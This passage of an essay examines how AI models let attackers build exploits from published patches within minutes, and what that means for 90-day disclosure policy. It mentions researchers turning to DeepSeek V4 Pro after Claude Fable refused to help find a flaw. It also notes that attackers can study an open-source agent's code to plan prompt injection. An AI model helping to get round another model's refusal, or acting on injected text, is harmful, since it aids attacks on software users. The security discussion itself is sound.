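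Madhavapeddy's main example is a patch that OCaml developers had shared for public discussion. Developers normally spent a few days discussing such a patch and released the fix within a week or two, but according to Willison, a website began receiving probes for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough description, using DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused to help. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough.

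The experiment is stronger evidence than the probes. Automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws, so the probes may have come soon after the patch partly by coincidence. Another researcher, Anand, got a result similar to the experiment's with React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Anand used a language model and React's published patches to build an attack in half an hour, which used to take experienced specialists days.

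Anand also describes waves of nearly identical reports arriving within days of someone using an AI tool to find a flaw, and asks how many other people find the same flaw without reporting it. He concludes that the 90-day disclosure window now protects nobody, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*.

That goes too far, because an attack built from a published patch is a reason to keep the patch private until the release is ready, as n8n does with critical fixes, rather than to publish the flaw sooner. Independent discovery is a better argument against long delays, since attackers may already know about a flaw that the maintainers are keeping secret. How likely this is depends on how hard the flaw was to find. Dahlman (2026), replying to Stanley, distinguishes a flaw found with a small model on a home computer from one that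 took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find.

Stanley (2026) considered publishing reports immediately. OpenStack already limited secrecy to 90 days, but handling so many reports privately was causing accidental leaks, and developers were using public AI services to write fixes for secret flaws. Publishing the reports would also let more people help. Dahlman replied that AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, so publication would add interruptions without producing fixes any sooner. Stanley decided to keep the existing system for now but use secrecy only where necessary.

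Projects could often shorten the delay without giving up secrecy, because part of it passes before anyone starts on a fix. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the security company Wiz, whose researchers used AI models to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP. They reported the flaws on 24 August 2026. PHP's team acknowledged them and began work on a fix 28 days later, on 21 September, and released it on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

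Attackers have even less need to wait for a patch with prompt injection, because they can read an open-source agent's code to learn what outside text it reads and which tools it has. Users can often protect themselves before a fix exists by removing a tool or requiring approval, but only if someone tells them about the flaw. A standard 90-day delay in publishing Khan's report to Cline would have ended on 1 April 2026, six weeks after the unauthorised release.
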